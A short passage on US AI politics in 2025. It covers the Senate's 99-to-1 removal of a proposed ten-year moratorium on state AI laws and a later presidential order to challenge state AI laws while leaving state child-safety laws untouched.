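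General concern about AI may have more effect on what politicians avoid doing than on what they do. In 2025 several large technology companies backed a proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill, after objections that included concerns about protecting children. That December, President Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws and to draft a federal law overriding them, but told them that the draft should not override state child-safety laws.
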